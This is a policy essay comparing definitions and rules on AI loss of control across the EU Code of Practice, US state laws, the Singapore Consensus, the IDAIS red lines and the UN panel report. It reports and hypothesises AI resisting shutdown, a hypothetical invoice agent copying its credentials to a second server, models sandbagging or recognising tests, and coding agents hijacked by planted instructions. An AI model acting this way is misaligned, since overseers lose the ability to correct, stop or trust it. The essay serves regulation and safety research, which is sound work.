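The third draft dropped large-scale illegal discrimination from the main list, where both earlier drafts had included it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that Recital 110 names discrimination and harm to privacy, yet neither was among the selected risks. This is a fair complaint about consistency, since the recital gives issues of control and discrimination half a sentence each, but only control became a compulsory heading.

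### The definition of July 2025

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as the risk that humans will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The three verbs improve on "control" because each describes something a company can test. The sentence doesn't specify whether people must lose all three abilities or just one. The chapter says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This favours the broader reading, that losing one ability is enough, because a model that nobody can shut down is a problem even if it still takes instructions.

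The word "reliably" makes the definition even easier to meet. In the shutdown experiments, a simple instruction to allow the shutdown didn't reliably stop Grok 4. But the researchers could have ended the program at any time. The definition doesn't specify whether shutting down a model means telling it to stop or turning off the computers it runs on. A provider would presumably argue for the second reading, under which hardly any current model would be a concern.

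The Code's term "humans" is vaguer than "the provider" or "anyone". If a gang steals a model and runs it on its own servers, the gang can still shut it down, so some humans have kept that ability. This would clearly not be loss of control under the 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition, but whether it would be under the Code's is arguable. The theft would in any case fall under the chapter's security rules.

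The word "model" also matters because the chapter applies to models, not the systems firms build with them. The invoice agent that copied its login details to a second server is a system. If it works by sending requests to a model in the provider's data centre, the provider can cut off every copy by closing the firm's account. The clerk has lost control of the agent, but humans can still shut down the model. The result would be different if the agent had copied the model's weights. Samwald and colleagues expect providers to consider the software around a model when they assess it, so the agent would still be relevant.

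The rest of the definition lists possible sources of these risks. A model might be misaligned, deceive people, seek power or resist attempts to change its goals. It might also reason about itself, copy or improve itself, or build and improve other AI without human help. Some of these are abilities and others are tendencies. Self-replication is harmless if a model only does it in a test, but resisting a change of goals is already a way of escaping control. Automated AI research is now listed only as a possible source of the risk, which is more sensible than the second draft's approach.

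Every item on the list concerns something a model is or does, so the list again omits the passive case. The word "may" suggests that other sources are possible, but a regulator would struggle to use this definition against the maker of an obedient model because its customers had grown dependent on it. Such a case fits better under the broader risks that providers must also consider, which include risks to critical sectors, risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. Providers have more freedom to decide that these risks aren't systemic.

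The Code's definition of loss of control doesn't require harm, or any minimum duration or cost. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, by comparison, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Elsewhere, the Code mentions irreversibility as a characteristic that can help make a risk systemic, but doesn't require it. Where the list of risks is unclear, signatories agree to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm.

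### What a provider has to do

Suppose the company whose model powers the invoice agent has signed the Code and is about to release a new version.

It first needs a safety framework, a document that describes how it will manage systemic risks. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the release and include estimates of when its models will reach more dangerous levels of capability.

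The company next identifies the risks its model might pose. It decides for itself which risks to include, except for four kinds that every signatory has to include, one of which is loss of control. A company that considers loss of control very unlikely can estimate a low probability for it, but can't leave it out. The company also has to write scenarios of how the risk might materialise, such as an agent obtaining an administrator's password and disabling the logging of its own actions.

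Then the company analyses the risk. It gathers general information, such as forecasts and reports of past incidents, and tests the model's capabilities and tendencies with methods that are at least state of the art. The tests must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most of these evaluations. They also ask for independent outside evaluators, unless the company has searched and found no qualified ones, or the model is no riskier than an earlier one that the company already considers safe.

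The company uses the scenarios and test results to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". A word may reflect more honestly how little anyone knows about the probability of losing control, but it is also much harder to prove wrong than a precise number.

After that, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including one that the model hasn't reached, and it must leave a safety margin. In a hypothetical example, a company might set a threshold at completing 60% of a set of replication tasks, with a margin of 15 percentage points in case the tests missed something. A model that scored 50% would then count as over the threshold, because the margin lowers it to 45%. The Code itself sets no numbers, so each company chooses its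 own tiers and must justify them.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It might monitor the model's written reasoning, give access only to vetted customers at first, or delay the release. It must also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and its security measures include isolating the model so that it can't copy its own weights elsewhere. The company then repeats the whole process, starting with risk identification.

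Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the company to show only favorable ones. The company normally submits the report by the day it releases the model, though the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days. For its most capable models, the company generally has to send an update at least every six months.

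### When something goes wrong

The company must also report serious incidents, with a deadline that depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
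| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The table has no row for loss of control. If a model spends a day ignoring every instruction to stop, but damages nothing and leaves its weights where they are, it doesn't clearly fit any row. The company may have to reassess the model and update its report, since the Code treats near misses as a reason to do so, but no deadline in days applies. The Code requires companies to prepare for a loss of control before any harm occurs, but most of its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on harm. The main exception is the row on cybersecurity, which covers a model that copies its own weights even if nobody is hurt.

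### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It would not count if the invoice agent emptied the firm's bank account and nobody could stop it.

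Another item on the list covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. This is the closest the law comes to making a near miss reportable, though a developer could dispute whether either condition was met.

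SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes escaping control. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

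A stolen model that follows a gang's instructions has evaded its developer's control but not its user's. Because of the words "or user", it meets this part of California's definition, although it wouldn't count as outside "anyone's" control in the international reports. California's threshold for damage is far higher than any in the Code. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. They have to do this before anyone is hurt, so the injury requirement limits incident reporting but not planning.

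The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 didn't use the term "loss of control". It required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or whose weights escaped, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. Amendments made before the law took effect brought its definitions largely into line with California's, though with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. They also removed the wording that described a loss of control most directly. Companies have an interest in consistent state laws, but the change means that regulators in both states will learn less from incidents in which nobody was hurt.

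The same clause is worth checking in Illinois' SB 315 and any other state's bill. Even when a law mentions loss of control prominently, regulators may learn very little if a developer has to report only after somebody has been injured.

### Does the law need a severity threshold?

Critics of the Code's approach think it asks companies to manage something too vague to measure. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*, calling cyberattacks "by far the most concrete" of the four compulsory risks. It argued that companies should be able to focus on immediate concerns without having to predict technology years ahead, and that the list of risks would shut smaller companies and researchers out of AI development.

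The point about measurement is partly right. There are good tests of whether a model can find security holes, and much weaker ones of whether it would resist its developers. But a threshold wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a model will resist shutdown and kill more than 50 people. It is easier to test whether the model resists shutdown at all.

The worry about smaller companies depends on how many of them the rules cover. The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But they also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If the Commission doesn't, Hugging Face's objection will become much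 stronger. The problem would then be the rule about who must comply, and raising the bar for what counts as loss of control would fix it only indirectly.

Supporters of a broad definition can point out that the duty is preventive. A fire code that applied only to fires that had killed 50 people would be easy to interpret but of little use. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and instructs providers to consider where research is heading. This is one answer to the evidence dilemma, with the drawback that providers will sometimes act on weak evidence.

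A broad definition makes it easy to show that a company has a duty, but not that the company has breached it. The AI Office doesn't have to prove that a model could cause a catastrophe before the company must test it for loss of control. Severity becomes an issue again when the company sets the initial criteria for acceptable risk. To win a dispute over those criteria or how the company applied them, the Office would have to show that the risk tiers were inappropriate, the tests out of date or the safety margin too thin. These are technical questions, and the company knows its model better than the Office does.

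California's threshold, by contrast, is an injury, which is comparatively easy to prove, and a developer knows exactly when it has to report one. But hardly any incident will qualify until something has gone badly wrong. It would probably be better to keep the broad definition for planning and add a specific trigger for reporting, such as a model that keeps running for more than an hour after an authorised person has tried to stop it. This would be as easy to check as an injury and would come much earlier. It would also produce some trivial reports about software bugs, which seems tolerable. Taxonomies that grade loss of control by severity could help decide which reports need urgent attention.

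### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission informally promised signatories that for a year it would respond to incomplete compliance with cooperation rather than treat it as a violation. Its enforcement powers over new models began in August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

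Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only, so xAI has accepted the Code's definition of loss of control but has chosen other ways to meet the rules on copyright and transparency. Meta isn't on the list. A company that hasn't signed still has to assess systemic risks, but it could in principle argue for a narrower definition of loss of control than the Code's.

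No fine, recall or formal finding about loss of control under the AI Act or SB 53 seems to have become public by early October 2026. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Two months is very little time for a regulator to investigate a large company, so the absence of penalties is very weak evidence about whether companies are complying. The AI Office may also have questioned companies privately, since it receives their reports in confidence and the public sees at most a summary.

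The Office's capacity is a more serious concern. In the same statement, the chairs and vice-chairs supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wrote that nobody at the Office had the job of tracking developments at the frontier of AI. A regulator in that position can check that a company has submitted its report on loss of control much more easily than it can check that the report is right.

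## The Singapore Consensus and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The AI Office can judge a company's report on loss of control only if somebody knows how to measure the risk. The Singapore Consensus lists research that might make such measurement possible. Its first edition came out in May 2025 and its second in July 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mostly Chinese and Western experts, instead named things that no AI system should do.

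### From eleven countries to thirteen

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight scientists wrote a draft that drew on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from governments, companies and academics. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented on it. The contributors spoke only for themselves, so the Euronews (2025) report that "leaders from 11 countries" attended makes the meeting sound more like a summit than it was.

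The 2026 edition used much the same procedure of comments and redrafting, without a vote. The committee grew from eight members to fourteen. The new members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. According to Casper and Mindermann, the contributors also included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the 2025 list had nobody from a large Chinese technology company. The companies' involvement matters because developers would have to run many of the tests.

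The procedure produces wording that few participants strongly object to. Someone who finds loss of control implausible can still agree that it needs more research, so agreement on what to study is weak evidence of how likely the contributors think the risk is.

### A borrowed definition

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus define loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Neither cites a source for this sentence, but it is nearly the definition in the January 2025 International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus kept this wording in July 2026, five months after the International AI Safety Report had changed its chapter on loss of control to describe regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible".

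The later edition removed the phrase "such as AGI", which described the advanced systems in the 2025 definition. The glossary defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. AGI was only an example, but naming it could suggest that less capable systems were irrelevant. Without the phrase, the definition more obviously covers a fairly narrow agent that nobody can get back under control.

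In both editions of the Singapore Consensus, loss of control includes people passively ceding control and AI systems undermining it "in pursuit of their own goals". Taken literally, that wording leaves out an agent that escapes because somebody told it to. Casper and Mindermann partly fill this gap with a new paragraph on people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and they also add gradual disempowerment. These additions broadened the Singapore Consensus's account of loss of control in the same year that the International AI Safety Report moved the passive kind into a footnote.

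Another, less welcome change is that the 2026 section omits the 2025 edition's statement that experts disagreed about the likelihood of loss of control, with views ranging from implausible to likely. The section does say that assessing the risk is still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but someone who read only that section wouldn't learn that some experts consider loss of control implausible.

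Both editions include, in the same words, the finding that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control. The July 2026 edition still cites the January 2025 report for this, even though the same section discusses Claude Mythos, a 2026 model. An 18-month-old source can't establish what a new model is unable to do, though the finding may have been correct, and Bengio's team had reached it again in February.

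### What researchers should measure

Casper and Mindermann ask researchers to assess and forecast six capabilities: acting autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research. They also ask how often and why systems use these capabilities. The 2025 edition limited this question to uses "against the preferences of their developers". The new edition drops those words, so researchers would also count a system that undermines control because its developer wanted it to. This fits the new paragraph on deliberate release.

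The 2026 edition adds precursors to track, including autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and agents that improve their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Test results for these precursors apply to a particular model, scaffold, environment, task and budget. If the invoice agent copied itself in an unmonitored test with £500 of computing credit, this wouldn't show that it could do so with £5 while being monitored. Casper and Mindermann treat such results as early evidence about components, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

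They are more alarmed about deliberate release. They report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", and mention two projects built around autonomous agents, Conway and Moltbook. They write that existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Their only sources for the two projects are the projects' own websites, which are weak evidence of how independent the agents are.

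By the Singapore definition, a system is out of control when there is no clear path to regaining control, but the section's list of measurements doesn't include how good that path is. Researchers could test this by letting a harmless agent copy itself around a closed network and timing how long technicians take to find every copy. A companion report on AI agents covers part of the problem by including interruptibility among its ten principles. For gradual disempowerment, the section suggests only better understanding and informed discussion.

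Tegmark and colleagues had also proposed estimating the probability that each promising control strategy would succeed. Their example was work by an MIT group on nested oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain. If a chain had three links, each of which held 90% of the time, and they failed independently, the whole chain would hold about 73% of the time:

$$0.9^3\approx0.73$$

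The 2026 section drops this proposal. That is a pity, because even a rough estimate of this kind would help a regulator decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

The 2026 edition's note for policymakers calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" and refers readers to the section on loss of control, but that section doesn't propose any. The International Dialogues had published a list of red lines more than two years earlier.

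### The five red lines from Beijing

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants set out five red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The borderline cases in the table are invented.

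| Red line | What no AI system should do | A borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | An online service that starts more copies of itself when traffic rises |
| Power-seeking | Take actions to unduly increase its power and influence | An agent that requests access to a second mailbox to finish a job |
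| Weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | A chatbot that teaches university chemistry |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An agent that a bank uses to test its own defences |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | A model that does badly in a test because of a software fault |

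The signatories named loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk but didn't define it. Their red lines on replication, power-seeking and deception describe ways a system might escape control. The red line on weapons is mainly about misuse, and the one on cyberattacks could apply to either misuse or loss of control.

The International AI Safety Reports define loss of control by its outcome, specifically whether people can regain control. But a red line is crossed as soon as the system takes the prohibited action. The invoice agent crossed the red line on replication when it set itself up on a second server, even if a technician could have wiped that server in five minutes.

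The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception go further, because they prohibit a system from being "able to" do these things. A model that can copy itself violates the line on replication even if it would never do so. The line on power-seeking, by contrast, applies to what a system does.

### What a ban on behaviour gains and loses

Red lines have the advantage of being testable before any harm occurs. Researchers can put an agent in a closed network and see whether it copies itself, but they can't confirm that control is irrecoverable until an attempt to recover it has failed. The Beijing signatories wanted the tests ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross one.

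Red lines are also easier to agree on than forecasts. If one government put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% and another put it at 27%, both could still ban AI systems from copying themselves without authorisation.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has since turned a similar list into tests. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the laboratory evaluated 18 models against red lines and early warning indicators for self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research and several other risks. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework behind the tests, so it is not a neutral source on them.

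These tests are better at showing that a system has crossed a line than that it hasn't. One success shows that an agent can copy itself, but an agent that fails a hundred times might still have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

A peculiar problem with the line on deception is that a model very good at misleading its examiners would pass. Casper and Mindermann give a practical example of this kind of doubt. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of its alignment.

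The main drawback of red lines is that harmless behaviour can cross them. The online service in the table copied itself for an ordinary reason, and it is unclear whether an engineer who set the rule months ago gave "explicit human approval and assistance". The word "unduly" in the line on power-seeking raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide how much influence is too much for an agent.

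DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) suggested that systems had already crossed some of the lines or soon would. It mentioned the coding tool Devin and Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that had produced messages demanding worship. Copilot is a poor example, because demanding worship doesn't give a chatbot any power. The article's point about replication is stronger now, because models have become much better at replication tests. If the line forbids the ability to replicate, governments may have to choose between banning useful models and ignoring the line. A ban on replication outside an operator-approved environment would be easier to defend.

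Red lines can also miss relevant cases. A hospital that can no longer run its wards without software has lost some control, even if the software never copied itself or deceived anyone. The replication line requires "human" approval but doesn't specify whose, so a criminal gang that approves and helps with each copy of its agent arguably satisfies the wording, at least if the agent couldn't copy itself without the gang.

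### Early warnings in Venice, evidence in Shanghai

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, dealt with what should happen before a system reaches a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may cross or approach a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

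This partly addresses the problem of harmless behaviour, because crossing a threshold leads to closer scrutiny rather than an immediate ban. The signatories also accepted that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model. They wanted monitoring after release, with automatic checks that could shut a model down if someone ran it in an environment its safety case didn't cover. But nobody yet knows how to produce a convincing numerical estimate of the chance of losing control.

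The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 was mainly about deception. The signatories said that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed, noted that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the statement also called for safety assurance from developers, systems that are safe by design, and verifiable red lines on actions AI must never take. This focus on actions improves on the Beijing statement, which was worded in terms of what AI should "be able to" do.

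Less than three months earlier, the Singapore Consensus had found that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, and five of the eight members of its planning committee went on to sign the Shanghai statement. The two claims are compatible, because a model can sabotage a monitor in an experiment without being able to escape its developer.

At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the priority was misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a statement mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, with loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. The signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, which would make misuse the more urgent problem even if they were as worried about loss of control as before.

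### What Chinese and Western signatures show

The signatures are good evidence that concern about loss of control extends beyond California and Western academics. The Beijing signatories listed by IDAIS included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. People of this standing in both countries endorsed the same specific prohibitions, which gives diplomats a text to start from.

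They don't show what most AI scientists in either country think. Participants were invited, and researchers already worried about extreme risks are more likely to be invited, accept and sign. Hundreds of sceptics could have been absent without affecting the result. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence of general opinion, despite its low response rate.

The four statements from 2023 to 2025 are not independent of one another, since Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all of them. Chinese and Western developers were also unevenly represented. The Beijing signatories included executives of Chinese AI developers but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

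The signatures don't commit any government. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in 2024, but officials can politely welcome a proposal from famous visitors without committing to it. Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is stronger evidence of official interest. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him as calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", and takes this as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has an interest in finding such signals.

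DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, is more cautious. It identifies the speech as Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that China's leaders are clearly worried about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's leading theory journal suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. Losing these would be closer to passive loss of control, and none of the red lines from Beijing would prevent it.

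## The UN scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026

The International Dialogues mostly attracted people who already took extreme risks seriously. The UN panel has a wider membership, including physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, so governments could learn something new from its view of loss of control. Its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), published on 1 July, contains strong statements about control, but it never defines loss of control, and some of the strongest statements have no reference.

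### Forty members and a broad consensus

The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to the OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. They serve for three years and come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The vote was on the panel's membership and took place months before the report existed, so it doesn't show that 117 governments accept the findings.

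The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so an autonomous weapon that stopped responding to its operators would be outside its remit, however the panel defined loss of control. The panel is supposed to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy, but it sometimes prescribes policy anyway. In its section on AI agents, it concludes that they are a change that "demands action", and asks for liability, oversight and incident-reporting rules that take account of who has operational control.

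The panel first met in March. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while its economics chapter gives a figure of roughly 60%, compares with 1940, and covers only American jobs. These discrepancies do not concern loss of control, but they are a reason not to read too much into a single word elsewhere in the report.

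Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all the members agreed. The disclaimer describes something weaker, a broad consensus in which nobody has to endorse every point. It says agreement was "broad, but not unilateral", which presumably means "not unanimous". Some members may therefore reject some of the sentences about control, and readers can't tell which members or which sentences.

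### Control without a threshold

The phrase "loss of control" appears five times in the report's nearly 60 pages, but the panel doesn't define it. The phrase isn't in the executive summary, which refers to the "controllability" of future systems and to methods for retaining control. The panel does explain what it means by deception, evaluation awareness and an AI agent, and it twice defines the "liar's dividend", the benefit a bad actor gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

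The section on agents comes closest, warning of the risk of "losing control of one or more AI agents". But it doesn't specify how long the loss must last or how hard it must be to reverse. If the invoice agent ignored the pause button for ten minutes and then stopped, the firm would have lost control of an agent by any ordinary reading. Under the February report, the incident would count only if regaining control were extremely costly or impossible.

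The security chapter lists loss of control among the main alignment risks, along with bias, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The panel writes that alignment concerns arise when AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values. This description fits an agent that escapes because of faulty training, but it may not fit one that escapes because a criminal told it to, since that agent is doing what one human wanted.

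The report has no entry for passive loss of control, though it contains some relevant evidence. In the governance chapter, the panel notes that AI can affect people's skills and lead them to over-rely on it, and cites an observational study of the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. Such evidence would help in judging whether a hospital could still manage without its software. The panel treats it as a matter of how countries build expertise and doesn't connect it with loss of control.

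The report also uses "control" in other senses. Countries that depend on foreign models may lose "practical control" over the standards and safeguards that come with them. Developers can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so the panel considers highly capable open-weight models difficult to control. Governments can use AI surveillance to increase their control over citizens.

These kinds of control can conflict. The panel rates outsiders' control over a proprietary model as "none" and over an open-weight model as "medium", so a country worried about dependence has a reason to prefer the open-weight model. But the developer of an open-weight model can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, and nobody could switch off every copy by closing an account. A minister who read that control was at risk, without reading which kind, might choose a policy that solved one of these problems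 and made another worse.

The final chapter lists gaps in the evidence but doesn't include loss of control, even though the security chapter describes keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem. The listed gaps concern productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, supply chains, the effectiveness of regulation, and effects on individuals and society. The panel presents the list as examples, so the omission doesn't mean that it considers the evidence on control sufficient.

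### "Grows significantly"

The panel's most direct claim is that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, but it cites no source for this. The section's opening passage, on the increasing autonomy of agents, cites *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a 2025 conceptual paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. The paper offers a way to classify agents by features such as their autonomy and the complexity of their goals, which can help researchers decide what to measure but can't show how fast a risk is growing.

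The claim is still plausible. An agent with a bank login can do things that a chatbot can't, and the February report includes access and permissions in one of the three conditions for loss of control. But how informative the claim is depends on the missing threshold. If each agent had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of escaping its operator for an hour, a thousand agents would produce about one incident per century, and a million agents would produce about ten a year. With a low threshold, the risk therefore grows simply because more people use agents. These hour-long incidents would be weak evidence about the chance of one that nobody can ever end.

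The panel's second argument concerns AI that helps build AI. It writes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. It adds, without a source, that this makes loss of control more likely because systems that might outsmart people are harder to control. The 75% figure is self-reported by one company, in a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The claim about loss of control also assumes that control methods won't improve as quickly as the systems do. That may well be right, but automated research could also speed up safety work.

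### "Lacking" or "underdeveloped"

The panel writes in its executive summary that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the governance chapter that they "remain underdeveloped". The second wording is easier to defend, since "lacking" could mean that there are none. The panel itself describes several promising ways to check on models, including reading a model's written reasoning and training a classifier on its internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. It notes that outside evaluators would need deeper access to commercial models to use the classifier.

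The reference for "underdeveloped" is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Such an agent is hard to design. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and none if someone presses its off-switch. It has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If its designers award 20 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself, or to behave so alarmingly that someone else does. If they make the two scores equal, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to give one to any copies it creates.

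Soares and his colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements. Their paper is a good reference for the claim that the problem is hard, but it came out in 2015, so it can't show that the problem was still unsolved in 2026. It also concerns idealised agents that maximise a score, which may not be a good description of a language model.

The claim is probably true, at least with the word "reliable" in it. In the shutdown experiments, models' compliance depended heavily on how researchers phrased the instructions, and few people would call a means of shutdown reliable if it depended on phrasing. The panel would have made a stronger case by citing those experiments here.

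### No scientific guarantees

The executive summary also states that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. The summary has no references, and the later chapters don't repeat the statement. It hardly needs a source, because nobody can guarantee that a new employee will follow instructions or that a car's brakes will never fail. The absence of a guarantee is compatible with a failure rate of one in ten or one in ten billion. Engineers have measured how often brakes fail and under what conditions, and it would have been more useful to point out that nobody has comparable figures for AI agents in general.

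The rest of the sentence is about accumulating evidence that agents are already violating instructions. This is a more substantial claim because it could turn out to be false. The summary gives the example of AI systems in laboratories that have violated safety instructions "to avoid being shut down". The word "to" attributes an aim to the models. Google DeepMind's researchers disputed that attribution, tracing the behaviour to conflicting instructions.

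The section on measurement contains a similar claim, that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, and cites *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey of other researchers' results by Peter Park and colleagues. The survey came out before Palisade Research reported its shutdown experiments in 2025, so it doesn't include them.

The references on testing are better, and both report experiments. For the claim that models may recognise tests, the panel cites *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues. For the claim that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, it cites *AI Sandbagging* (2025), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues. According to that paper's subtitle, models "can" underperform strategically. The panel writes that a model could do this because people told it to or because it chose to "autonomously".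 An experiment on what models can do is far better evidence that they could follow such an instruction than that they would choose to underperform.

The report's passages on cybersecurity contain some of its clearest measurements of agents acting against their operators' wishes. Attackers hid instructions in documentation and code that widely used coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, though typical rates may be much lower. The panel doesn't classify this as loss of control, and under the February definition it usually wouldn't be, because the attacker controls the hijacked agent, although that distinction may matter little to a firm whose files the agent is deleting.

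### Why July sounds more worried than February

The February report concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The panel's report does not mention this finding, although it cites the February report seven times for points such as the evidence dilemma and the weakness of existing rules. Those citations appear under two different numbers because the reference list includes the February report twice. The panel's report also leaves out the disagreement among experts about whether loss of control is plausible, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's mandate.

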